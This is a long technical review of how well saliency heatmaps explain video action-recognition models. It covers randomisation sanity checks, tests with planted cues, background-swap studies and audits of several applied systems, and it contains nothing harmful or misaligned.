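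Vasu and colleagues' experiment is more convincing than the proof. They built artificial masks of different sizes, taking a fixed fraction of each mask from the top of a gradient-based ranking and the rest at random. When that fraction was 90%, growing the mask from 5% to 60% of the clip raised the insertion score from 0.314 to 0.505, or 61%. The deletion score improved by only 10%, from 0.242 to 0.218. The difference was smaller for masks that were mostly random. Some of the gain on insertion is deserved, since a larger mask of the same precision contains more of the parts that matter. Vasu and colleagues also have a stake in the result, because their method, which makes separate masks for appearance and motion, produces small masks that often score worse than other methods' masks on insertion and usually score better on deletion.

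Huang and Chan found a related bias in tests of language models. These tests keep each word with a probability equal to its score. A method whose scores average 0.6 therefore keeps about six words in ten, while one whose scores average 0.3 keeps about three, and the first can look better just because the model gets more of the text. To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words, and repeat the comparison for different shares. A similar correction should be possible for video by comparing only masks of equal size.

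### Randomising the model

A heatmap that reports what a model learned should change when that learning is undone. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They worried that some saliency methods behave like edge detectors, simple programs that mark sharp changes of brightness in a picture. An edge detector doesn't use a classifier, yet its output for a photograph of a bird outlines the bird, where people expect the evidence to be.

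"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down until nothing learned is left. For Inception v3, a large image classifier, this took 17 steps. A variant randomises a single layer and leaves the others trained. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. Such a network can memorise the wrong labels but does no better than chance on new images. Both tests compare the new heatmaps with those of the properly trained network, by eye and with several measures of similarity.

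| Method | How it makes the map | After randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain gradient** | Gradient of the class score for each pixel | Changed |
| **Grad-CAM** | Weighted sum of feature maps | Changed, but one similarity measure stayed high |
| **Guided backpropagation** | Gradient without the negative values on the way back | Hardly changed |
| **Guided Grad-CAM** | Grad-CAM map times guided backpropagation map | Hardly changed |
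| **Gradient times input** | Gradient of each pixel times the pixel's value | Looked similar, but the signs changed |
| **Integrated Gradients** | Like gradient times input, but averaged over versions of the picture from blank to complete | Looked similar, but the signs changed |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that gradients and Grad-CAM pass their tests, while guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM fail. In one example, guided backpropagation gave almost the same map of a hand X-ray for a trained network as for one with completely random weights. This failure strengthens the earlier doubts about SWAG-V, which relies on guided backpropagation.

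Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than this summary suggests. One of the measures was SSIM, which compares the brightness and structure of small patches in two images. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores stayed high as the weights were randomised, close to those of the two methods that failed. The coarseness of its heatmaps might explain the high scores, since two smooth blobs can look alike patch by patch even when they come from different models.

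The paper also explains why an untrained network can produce a sensible-looking map. In a network with a single convolutional filter followed by a step that sets negative values to zero and adds up the rest, the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the filter's nearby responses are positive. The pattern of positive responses is the same throughout a plain area, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, and the edge stands out in the map. Methods that multiply by the input have another problem. They give a black pixel, whose value is 0, a score of 0 whatever its gradient is, so a white digit on a black background always shows up in the map.

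### Criticism of the randomisation test

A map scores well on the randomization test if it changes, even for no reason. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that maps of pure noise get close to the best possible result on SSIM, because two unrelated patches of noise share no structure. Plain gradients look a lot like noise in many networks, which may explain part of their good result.

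Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can use it, whether trained or random, so the lake should be blank in the map before and after the upper layers are randomised. They tested this on VGG-16, keeping the trained layers up to the twelfth and randomising the rest. Lake, skin and grass stayed mostly irrelevant, while faces and the outline of a fish stayed visible. In networks with skip connections, which copy values past a layer, randomising that layer may also leave the output largely unchanged.

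The two kinds of test also rank methods differently. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of images and measured the effect on the model's output, guided backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient, the opposite of the randomisation result. A developer's choice of method would therefore probably depend on which test they used.

Binder's argument about lower layers has less force when every layer is random. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) offers an explanation for that case. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so trained and untrained networks may both respond to it, which should make their maps look similar. The task would then be at fault, not the saliency method. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks where only part of the picture determines the label. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as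 an espresso and a baboon, and labeled the pair by the espresso alone. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both marked the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. Both methods therefore pass on these tasks, although the evidence is mainly example maps. Yona and Greenfeld still agree that a method that ignores the model is useless for explaining it, but they think the test may be too weak to separate the methods people use.

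Passing the randomisation test therefore shows little about any particular map. Grad-CAM's maps can change with the weights, and so pass the test, but still have the averaging fault.

### Planting a cue

The most direct test is to explain a model whose reliance on a cue is already known. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made such models by altering the training images of one category. They used hand X-rays that show a child's stage of development, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. The planted cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of children before puberty.

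To check whether a model relied on the cue, they took images that the model did not assign to the altered category, added the cue, and counted how many the model then assigned to that category. They classed a model as relying on the cue if more than 85% of the images switched, and as clean if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and category.

The study tested three kinds of explanation. The first was heatmaps, made with plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image), Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM. The second was a concept method, TCAV, which measured how much a category's score depended on a concept the user had specified, such as the tag. The third was influence functions, which listed the training images that most affected a prediction.

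When the user knew about the tag or the stripes and looked at an image containing them, the heatmaps marked them. But the heatmaps also marked the tag for clean models. The table gives the SSIM between each method's map and an ideal map that marks only the tag. In each cell, the first number is for models that relied on the tag and the second is for clean models.

| | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
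|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain gradient** | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| **SmoothGrad** | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| **Integrated Gradients** | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| **Guided backpropagation** | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the two kinds of model produced maps that matched the tag almost equally well, and with plain gradients the clean models' maps matched it slightly better. Someone who saw the tag light up would learn very little about whether the model relied on it. Some clean models may have used the tag a little, because the check counts only changes of category and would miss smaller changes in confidence. Even so, these maps would lead people to suspect models that behave well.

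The background blur was the hardest cue to find. The heatmaps did not reliably reveal it even when the user knew what to look for. A map that correctly highlighted the background would still not show that the model was using its sharpness.

The results were also poor when the user did not know about the cue and saw only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of cue-reliant and clean models on such images and concluded that the maps gave no usable warning. For hand X-rays, where the cue was a tag, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other methods, so most of the maps did differ. The difference may be noise, given what Binder and colleagues showed about SSIM. Even if it is real, a user normally has no clean model to compare against.

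Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate dog-breed models on a scale from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). Among those who had not been told about possible cues, the median rating of models that relied on such cues was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 with none. The explanations seem to have made people more cautious, but did not lead them to reject the models. Among those who had been told, only the TCAV group rejected the cue-reliant model, with a median rating of 2, while the heatmap group's median was still 3.

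### Is the information in the heatmap after all?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about hidden cues than people can see. They replaced the human user with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 60. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy at telling the two kinds of model apart, so guessing would score 0.5.

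The images were simple computer-generated shapes, and the cues were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. Heatmaps from Integrated Gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on the dSprites image set and between 0.99 and 1.00 on the 3dshapes set. On 3dshapes, the classifier was almost always right even when the image lacked the cue and belonged to an unrelated category. People could see nothing obviously unusual in those heatmaps.

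Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the measures used by Adebayo and colleagues. In a made-up example, they compared ideal heatmaps with random ones. The ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 for similarity to the correct map (SSIM) and the random ones 0.965, so the measure barely separated them. The Explainer Divergence Scores were 0.82 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.51 for the random ones. The 0.965 is surprising because Adebayo and colleagues found an SSIM of nearly zero between two random images. SSIM contains constants that depend on the assumed range of values, so different settings might explain the discrepancy.

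The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The classifier learned from models that the experimenters had labelled and that all relied on the same cue. To build such a detector for the invented rehabilitation clinic, a developer would first have to suspect the walking frame and then train many models with and without it. Once they suspected it, it would be much simpler to film patients with and without a walking frame and compare the grades. Cardozo and colleagues show that a hidden cue can leave traces in the heatmaps, which could be useful for future methods, but a physiotherapist looking at a single model's maps still can't recognise those traces.

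### From images to video

Deletion and insertion already work on video, and on skeleton models if researchers perturb joints instead of pixels. Almost all the evidence on randomisation and planted cues, however, comes from still images. Researchers can randomise the weights of any network, but the results could be harder to interpret for video. The video counterpart of an edge detector would be a program that marks whatever changes between frames. In the clinic's clips only the patient moves, so this program would highlight the patient's legs without using a model. If an untrained video network also responds to movement, its heatmaps could look convincing too.

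Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings on planted cues hold for other kinds of data, such as time series. The false alarms in the table can't be assumed to apply to Grad-CAM, though its averaging fault could produce the same effect. The result on background blur is the most worrying for video, because recordings differ in many ways that aren't confined to one part of the frame. If the clinic filmed its weaker patients on the ward with an older camera, a model could learn to give low grades to shaky or heavily compressed video. No highlighted region would reveal this, and a reviewer who had not thought of the camera would have no reason to look for it.

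### A good score can belong to a map of a shortcut

Deletion and insertion also can't show whether the model used the right evidence, whatever replaces the removed pixels. Suppose the clinic's model bases its grades on the walking frame, and the heatmap marks the walking frame. Blurring it out changes the grade at once, and restoring it to a blurred clip brings the grade back. The map scores very well on both tests because it is faithful, even though the model relies on the wrong thing. A sound model with a faithful map of the knees would get much the same scores. Vasu and colleagues make a similar reservation about their own masks, which they use to find candidate shortcuts. Confirming a shortcut takes a further intervention, such as filming the same patient standing up with and without the walking frame.

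## When the model really does rely on the scene

Many video classifiers recognise an action partly by where it takes place. A heatmap that highlights the background may therefore be accurate, and the problem may be in the model. Researchers can check this without a heatmap by keeping the person's movement and changing the scene. Such tests have found that several types of model rely heavily on the background. Audits of practical systems have depended more on heatmaps, and their follow-up tests often don't establish what the model used.

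### The tennis court

A Grad-CAM map of a Video Swin Transformer from Saha and colleagues highlighted a tennis court but not the players. The model may have relied on the court, in which case the map is accurate. But the map could also highlight the court if the model relied on the players, because attention can carry information about them into the tokens that cover the court.

The map can't show whether the model relied on the court or the players, but changing the clip could. If the model relied on the court, it should still answer "playing tennis" when people dance there, and it should become less confident when the same players hit the ball in a car park. If it relied on the players, the car park should make little difference. Saha and colleagues measured how the category responded to cropped clips of a player, a racket and a ball, but they did not try these changes or test the court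 as a concept.

### Same movement, different scene

Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) wrote in *Mimetics* that a tennis court leads models to predict tennis whatever people do on it, and they cited earlier studies that found the same bias in the datasets. They covered the people in Kinetics, a collection of clips of 400 human actions, with grey boxes. A 3D convolutional network trained on the original clips still named the right action in 38.7% of the covered clips, compared with 74.5% of the originals. The boxes moved with the people and so revealed a little of their movement, but probably not enough to explain the 38.7% accuracy.

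This shows that the scene and the objects in it are often enough for a correct answer, but not what a model does when the scene doesn't match the person's action. To test that, researchers use a swap test, which cuts a person out of one clip and pastes them onto the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) describes HAT, the toolkit that makes these clips. It erases the original person from the background clip, fills the hole with plausible scenery and adds the new person.

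A weakness of swap tests is that they move people without their equipment. *Learn2Augment* (2022), which pastes clips together to make extra training data, moves objects along with people because a guitar or violin is a strong clue to the action. If a swap test puts a violinist without a violin on a baseball field and the model answers "baseball", the missing violin may be part of the reason.

Mimed actions avoid this problem, since there is no object to lose. Weinzaepfel and Rogez collected 713 clips of people miming actions from 50 of the Kinetics categories. The network classified only 8.6% of them correctly. In one clip, football players mime bowling on a football pitch, and the network labelled it "shooting goal (soccer)". The missing scene is only part of the reason for the low accuracy, because mime artists exaggerate and some categories differ only in the food that people eat.

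The mimes also offer a rare chance to check a heatmap against the network's accuracy. For archery, the class activation map lay mostly on the bow and less on the archer, and the network recognised none of the 19 mimed archery clips. The two results agree, but the network fails on most mimes, so it would probably have failed on many of these even if it had not relied on the bow.

In *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025) gained more control by animating a computer-generated figure with recorded movements. The figure makes the same movement in front of a blank background, a matching one (a basketball court for a basketball shot) or a mismatched one (a living room). They tested vision-language models, which take pictures and a written question as input and answer in words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the six models.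 Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| | Blank | Matching | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 1.5 Flash** | 52.3 | 68.6 | 37.2 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 41.9 | 66.3 | 37.2 |
| **Qwen 2.5 VL (7B)** | 39.5 | 68.6 | 32.6 |
| **Phi 3.5** | 29.1 | 73.3 | 31.4 |
| **People** | 99.6 | 98.5 | 99.2 |

Only the background changed, so any differences beyond chance must come from it. Each condition has 86 clips, so one clip is worth more than a percentage point, and Phi's small gain with the wrong background is not meaningful. The matching background helped much more than the mismatched one hurt. This may be because Cho and colleagues drew the wrong options at random from other actions, so usually none of them fit the living room.

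Scenes can also bias models towards actions with no obvious connection to the movement. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) reports that an autumn park scene made models favour a few labels, such as golf, whatever the animated person was doing.

### How often models name the background

*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) tested three types of model on swapped clips. Slow-Only, a variant of SlowFast, is an ordinary classifier with a fixed list of categories. CLIP and SigLIP2 were trained to match pictures with text, so they classify a clip by picking the category name that best fits its middle frame, the only one they are given. InternVL3 is a video language model, which answers questions about a series of frames.

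The study measures swap human accuracy, the share of clips for which the model predicts the pasted person's action, and swap background error, the share for which it predicts the action that belongs to the background. In the table, "neither" is the remainder.

| | Person's action (%) | Background's action (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choice of 400 actions** | | | |
| Slow-Only | 11.7 | 26.2 | 62.1 |
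| CLIP | 4.3 | 15.1 | 80.6 |
| SigLIP2 | 4.1 | 20.0 | 75.9 |
| **Choice of five actions** | | | |
| Slow-Only | 35.8 | 55.4 | 8.8 |
| CLIP | 29.3 | 53.7 | 17.1 |
| SigLIP2 | 25.5 | 58.9 | 15.6 |
| InternVL3 (8B) | 40.3 | 48.8 | 10.9 |
| InternVL3 (78B) | 45.7 | 48.4 | 5.9 |

The five options always included the person's action and the background's action, so random guessing would pick each 20% of the time. Every model chose the background's action more often than the person's. InternVL3 came closest to an even split. Its larger versions chose the person's action more often than its smaller ones did, but chose the background's about as often. When shown more frames, it chose the person's action more often and the background's less often, which suggests that movement helps the model rely less on the scene.

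A low background error can be misleading. With 400 categories to choose from, CLIP has a lower background error than Slow-Only, mainly because it usually predicts neither action. When it does predict one of the two, it predicts the background's action 78% of the time, compared with 69% for Slow-Only. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information* also defines the background error differently, as a share of the wrong answers only, which would raise Slow-Only's from 26.2% to 29.7%.

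The bias depends heavily on the scene. When the background came from "presenting weather forecast", CLIP gave that answer for 89% of the clips, whatever the person was doing. When it came from "dancing ballet" or "playing clarinet", CLIP never named the background's action. Zhou and colleagues explain that the bias is strongest for distinctive scenes that nearly always go with one action. A tennis court seems to be such a scene, so the map in the tennis example is more likely to have been accurate, though this evidence comes from a different model and doesn't concern that clip.

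Telling a model to ignore the background helped a little. GPT-4o mini had a background error of 51.4% with a neutral question and 47.0% when the question included an instruction to focus on the person. The best of 20 prompts written by a second model reduced this to 41.6%. When the instruction was to look only at the background, the error was 53.0%, so the model apparently used the background nearly as much with the neutral question.

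Zhou and colleagues tested only a handful of models, none newer than 2025, and they note that artificial clips may not reflect how models behave on real ones. Swapped clips may also look strange enough to cause errors unrelated to the scene, but strangeness alone wouldn't explain why the wrong answers match the background so often.

### Blanking out everything except the person

One way to stop a model from relying on the background is to remove it from the input. Zhou and colleagues trained versions of Slow-Only from scratch on 50 of the Kinetics categories. One version was trained on clips in which a segmentation program had blanked out everything except the person. Another had two branches, one for the original clip and one for the segmented person. A third was trained on the original clips and an equal number of clips in which the person appeared on an unrelated background.

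| Training input | Accuracy on ordinary clips (%) | Person's action, swapped clips (%) | Background's action, swapped clips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original clips** | 49.9 | 9.6 | 23.4 |
| **Person only** | 23.5 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| **Original and person, two branches** | 51.5 | 12.8 | 19.8 |
| **Original clips plus unrelated backgrounds** | 46.6 | 14.7 | 14.4 |

The person-only version has no access to the background, so, as expected, it does equally well on ordinary and swapped clips, and it predicts the background's action about as often as random guessing among 50 categories would (2%). But its accuracy on ordinary clips is less than half the original version's.

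The loss of accuracy after segmentation doesn't show that more than half of the original accuracy came from shortcuts, because segmentation also removed the objects people were using and kept only one person per clip. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a swimmer without water, who is hard to distinguish from someone making similar movements on land. The other two versions kept most or all of the accuracy, but both still predicted the background's action more often than chance.

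Whether the lost information should count as a shortcut depends on the task. Water is good evidence of swimming if the model sorts holiday videos, but it shouldn't affect the result if the model grades a swimmer's technique. A skeleton model goes further than segmentation by also removing the person's appearance.

### A sanitiser bottle and an injured arm

In *Designing a Computer-Vision Application*, Zhong, Reibman and colleagues (2021) filmed students washing their hands in two rooms of a food laboratory. For each of three camera views, they trained a separate classifier to tell four actions apart. For "rub hands with water" in the first room, the Grad-CAM map covered the hands and the running water, but also the tap and a bottle of hand sanitiser. In one view of the second room, the map covered little besides the hands and water.

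They then hid the bottle behind a black patch in the test images. The average score for "rub hands with water" (before the softmax) fell from 4.71 to 2.39 in the first room, but only from 4.99 to 4.44 in the second. Neither model's answers changed.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the first model relies heavily on the bottle. The bottle probably contributed, since a similar patch had much less effect in the other room, although that room had a different model and layout. But "heavily" seems too strong. The softmax turns these average scores into a confidence of about 99% with the bottle visible and 87% with it hidden, so the model remained confident without it. Hiding the bottle also raised the score for "apply soap" from −2.86 to 0.08. Perhaps students who reached for the soap tended to block the camera's view of the bottle, so a visible bottle counted as evidence against "apply soap".

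The first room's model was right 91.7% of the time in its own view, but only 5.9% and 30.2% of the time in the two views of the other room. The bottle and the tap may not be to blame, because the model with the sensible-looking map failed too. Its accuracy fell from 97.1% in its own view to 33.3% in the first room, and to 43.4% with the second camera in its own room. Camera angle, lighting and layout all changed between views, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. But a map confined to the hands and water did not guarantee that the model would work elsewhere.

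Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026), in *ATRACT*, used Grad-CAM on a system meant to help medics judge casualties from drone video and body sensors. Cadets acted out the injuries. In the arm-injury example, the highlights from the system's small convolutional network fell partly on the background, which the researchers count as a weakness of the model. They may be right, since the network mistook arm injuries for someone walking and collapsing. However, they didn't test whether changing the background changed the answer, and Grad-CAM's averaging fault can make it highlight places that a network ignores. Nearly all the accuracies in the paper are multiples of one seventh, so the test set may have contained as few as seven clips, which is too few to tell how common the problem is.

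### The basketball audit

*Explaining Basketball Shot Classifications with Grad-CAM* (Tian and Cohen, 2026), a short preliminary study, combined heatmaps with a test of the region they highlighted. Tian and Cohen trained R(2+1)D on television clips of basketball shots in eight categories (four shot types, each made or missed). They wanted to know whether the model relied on shortcuts, such as a scoreboard change, instead of the shot. Its accuracy was 69.3% on 1,121 test clips from five games.

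A deletion test supported the heatmaps: the model's confidence fell faster when the highlighted parts were blurred first than when parts were blurred in random order. Tian and Cohen then inspected the maps of twenty clips and found that most highlights lay near the middle of the frame. To test that region, they blurred the central 60-by-60-pixel square of each 112-by-112 frame in every test clip. As a control, they blurred a same-sized square at a random place in each clip.

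| | Accuracy (%) | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| **No blur** | 69.3 | – |
| **Random square blurred** | 50.9 | 18.4 |
| **Central square blurred** | 43.7 | 25.6 |

The central blur cost 7.2 points more than the random one. Tian and Cohen take this as a sign that the model relies on regions relevant to the task. Their inference goes like this:

1. Blurring the central square lowers accuracy more than blurring a square elsewhere.
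2. The central square contains the evidence relevant to the shot.

Therefore the model relies on the evidence relevant to the shot.

The control doesn't really test the first premise, because a 60-pixel square has no room to avoid the centre of a 112-pixel frame. The central square runs from pixel 26 to pixel 86 in each direction, and a random square can start anywhere from 0 to 52. If it starts at $x$, the two squares share $60 - |x - 26|$ pixels in that direction. Assume that every starting point is equally likely, and that the horizontal and vertical positions are independent. The average distance between $x$ and 26 is then 13 pixels, so the squares share 47 of their 60 pixels in each direction, and the average overlap in area is

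$$\left(\frac{47}{60}\right)^2 \approx 61\%$$

Even a square in the corner of the frame overlaps the central square by 34 pixels in each direction, or about 32% of its area. The study therefore compares blurring the whole central square with blurring about three fifths of it.

This flaw probably makes the centre look less important than it is. Suppose, as a rough guide, that accuracy falls in proportion to the area blurred, at one rate inside the central square and at another outside it. Blurring the whole central square lowers accuracy by 25.6 points, so blurring 61% of it should lower accuracy by about 15.7. Blurring the random squares lowers it by 18.4 points, which leaves 2.7 for the 39% of their area outside the centre. Blurring a full square outside the centre would then lower accuracy by about 7 points, compared with 25.6 for the central square. Real networks don't respond this neatly,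 but the first premise is likely to be true despite the weak control. A better control would blur two strips, each 16 pixels high, along the top and bottom of the frame. Together they have almost the same area as the central square and don't touch it.

The second premise is the bigger problem. Television cameras follow the play, so the central square often contains the shooter, the ball and the net, but it can also contain defenders, floor markings and part of the crowd. Tian and Cohen acknowledge that blurring the centre doesn't separate the player, ball, net and background. A model that used the floor markings would also lose accuracy when the centre was blurred.

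The overall accuracy also combines two tasks, recognising the type of shot and telling whether the ball went in. If made and missed shots were equally common, a model that recognised every shot type from the players' positions but guessed the outcome would still be right half the time. Separate accuracies for shot type and outcome would show whether the blur affected one more than the other.

The scoreboard's influence is also untested. It usually sits near an edge of the picture, where the central blur leaves it sharp. If the score changes before the clip ends, the scoreboard could show whether the shot went in. Covering only the scoreboard would directly test whether the model relies on it, and Tian and Cohen suggest training and testing with it masked in future work.

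### From twenty clips to the rest

The third premise in the argument from a well-placed heatmap was that what holds for the clips inspected holds for the rest. Tian and Cohen inspected five maps for each type of shot:

| | Most highlighted |
|---|---|
| **Two-point shots** | Shooter and net in all five |
| **Mid-range shots** | Area under the net in all five |
| **Free throws** | Area under the net in all five |
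| **Three-point shots** | Shooter in two, shooter and courtside crowd in three |

In all twenty, the highlights hardly moved during the clip, which may only reflect the two time steps in R(2+1)D's last layer.

The crowd was less bright than the shooter in the heatmap, but Tian and Cohen say they can't rule out a shortcut. The crowd may also be highlighted just because it is close to the shooter. A player who takes a three-point shot from the corner stands right beside the front row, so the shooter and the spectators can easily share one of the heatmap's coarse cells. Replacing the spectators with an empty stand, without changing the shooter, would show whether the crowd matters.

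Twenty maps are weak evidence of how common a pattern is. Tian and Cohen don't explain how they chose the clips, but suppose they picked them at random. They mention no map that highlighted the scoreboard. If 14% of all clips had such maps, a random sample of twenty would still miss every one of them about 5% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, we therefore can't rule out a rate just below 14%, or about 150 of the 1,121 test clips. For a single type of shot, with only five maps, the limit is 45%. Three of the five maps for three-point shots highlighted the crowd, which at the same confidence level is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

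A larger sample would narrow these ranges, but only for clips of the same kind. All the test clips came from five televised professional games. A coach's video of practice in a school gym has no courtside crowd or scoreboard graphic, and no camera operator keeps the ball in the middle of the frame. Even 1,121 well-placed maps from the television clips wouldn't show what the model relies on in the coach's video.

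## Telling appearance from motion in an explanation

A heatmap that highlights a moving hand doesn't show whether the model used the hand's appearance or its movement. The second premise in the argument from a well-placed heatmap depends on this difference, because the behaviour being judged is usually a movement. Researchers have tried to separate the two, mostly by stopping the movement in a clip and measuring what changes. These methods can find frames that matter to a model, but a frame can matter for its appearance even if the model ignores movement.

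### Why one heatmap merges the two

**Appearance evidence** is anything a single frame contains, such as colours, objects and posture. **Motion evidence** exists only in the order of the frames and the differences between them. A 3D convolutional filter covers several frames and usually responds to both, so a heatmap gives each pixel one number for their combined effect.

Suppose a hand moves into a dark part of the picture, and one pixel's value rises from 0 in the first frame to 4 in the second. An appearance model's score is the pixel's value in the second frame. A motion model's score is the second value minus the first. The heatmap shows each gradient multiplied by the pixel's value.

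| | Score | Heatmap (frame 1, frame 2) | Score when frozen on frame 1 | Score when frozen on frame 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Appearance model** | 4 | 0, 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **Motion model** | 4 | 0, 4 | 0 | 0 |

The two heatmaps are identical. Freezing the clip on its second frame distinguishes the models, because only the appearance model keeps its score. Freezing it on the first frame doesn't, because that frame doesn't show the hand. The choice of frame therefore affects any method that freezes clips.

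Separating appearance from motion narrows down what evidence a model used, but someone still has to decide whether the model should have used it. Appearance can be legitimate evidence, since a physiotherapist can learn something from a still picture of a patient leaning heavily on the armrests. Motion can also mislead a model. If a nurse reaches out to steady the weaker patients, the model could learn to grade the nurse's movement.

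### Subtracting what still frames explain

Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions*, explained a C3D network that they had trained on UCF-101, a collection of clips of 101 activities. They used deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the class score backwards through the layers until each pixel has a share of it, called its relevance. Their method has three steps:

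1. Compute the relevance map for the whole clip.
2. Take each frame separately, repeat it to make a clip without movement, and compute the map for the same class.
3. Subtract each frame's own map from its part of the original map.

The remaining relevance should come from motion. The clip repeats the same frame because filling the rest with black would create a sudden change, which the network could process as motion.

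In a clip of a man doing pull-ups, the original map marked most of the scene, especially the edges of objects. After the subtraction, positive relevance remained on his head and the core of his body, mainly at the top and bottom of the exercise. Relevance on the metal frame and a watermark became negative. Hiley and colleagues suggest that the sharp change of movement at the top and bottom was important to the network.

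The network's predictions for the frozen clips are more direct evidence, because they don't depend on subtracting one map from another. For four frames of the same pull-ups video, it predicted "wall push-ups", "golf swing" and, twice, "clean and jerk", so none of these stills was enough for it to recognise the exercise. Some of the errors may have happened because the network was trained on moving clips, not frozen ones.

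The subtraction is only an approximation, as Hiley and colleagues acknowledge. The appearance map should be part of the original map, but a frame sometimes had more relevance for "pull-ups" when frozen than in the moving clip. The two maps describe the network's responses to different inputs, so their difference needn't equal the contribution of motion. The negative values on the watermark therefore don't show that it counted against "pull-ups".

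In *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models*, Hiley, Preece and colleagues (2020) describe selective relevance, a processing step that extracts the motion-related part of maps from several explanation methods. The step is fast enough to use while developing a model. They found that their 3D convolutional network relied heavily on spatial context, which agrees with the evidence from swapped backgrounds. They also say they measured the size of this bias, which is a stronger claim because any motion evidence the step misses would make the network look more dependent on appearance than it is.

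### Freezing and reversing frames

Mänttäri and colleagues search for the frames whose movement matters most to the prediction. They give each frame a mask value between 0 and 1. At 1, a copy of the previous frame replaces the frame, and values in between blend the two. Gradient descent then adjusts the mask $m$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(m) + F_c(m)$$

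The first term penalises long masks, and the second (total variation) penalises masks that switch on and off repeatedly. $F_c(m)$ is the model's score for the class after the masked frames are frozen. The result is one or a few short runs of frames that lower the score as much as possible when frozen.

They also play the selected frames backwards. If the mask selects frames 4 to 8, the network receives frames 1, 2, 3, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 9 and so on. Freezing the frames removes the movement, while reversing them only changes its direction.

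Mänttäri and colleagues compared I3D, a 3D convolutional network, with a convolutional LSTM (C-LSTM), a recurrent network that reads frames in order and updates a memory at each step. They trained both on Something-Something V2, which has more than 220,000 clips in 174 categories. The categories describe what happens to an object, such as "moving something up", so recognising the object isn't enough. They also used KTH, a smaller set of six actions that includes boxing, running and clapping.

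Playing entire Something-Something clips backwards reduced I3D's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.43 to 0.09 and the C-LSTM's from 0.23 to 0.05. This shows that both networks used the order of the frames. Some answers marked wrong may have described the reversed clips correctly, since a reversed clip of something moving up shows it moving down. On KTH, reversal lowered each network's score by only 0.06. Mänttäri and colleagues suggest that this is because KTH's categories have distinctive spatial features. The drop may also be small because clapping, one of the KTH actions, looks much the same in both directions.

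Three of their clips illustrate how freezing and reversing can reveal different things. The numbers are the network's confidence in its answer.

| | Original | Frozen | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moving something up** | | | |
| I3D | 0.804 | 0.016 | 0.667 |
| C-LSTM | 0.546 | 0.121 | 0.764 |
| **Moving two things past each other** | | | |
| I3D | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.414 |
| C-LSTM | 0.788 | 0.392 | 0.537 |
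| **Clapping** | | | |
| I3D | 0.999 | 0.026 | 0.999 |
| C-LSTM | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.996 |

For clapping, I3D's prediction depended on the hands moving but not on the direction of the movement. The C-LSTM's confidence stayed the same when the selected frames were frozen. It may have recognised the posture, or the frames outside the mask may have contained enough clapping. Heatmaps that highlighted the hands for both networks would not have shown this difference between them.

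On 1,575 Something-Something clips from eleven categories, the mask covered an average of 6.2 of 16 frames for I3D and 9.9 for the C-LSTM. Freezing frames usually lowered confidence more than reversing them. The gap averaged 0.20 for I3D and 0.08 for the C-LSTM, so the C-LSTM was relatively more sensitive to direction. Mänttäri and colleagues think this may be because I3D compresses time from layer to layer until it responds to a few short events. The C-LSTM passes its results for every time step to the final layer, so more frames have to be frozen before the evidence disappears.

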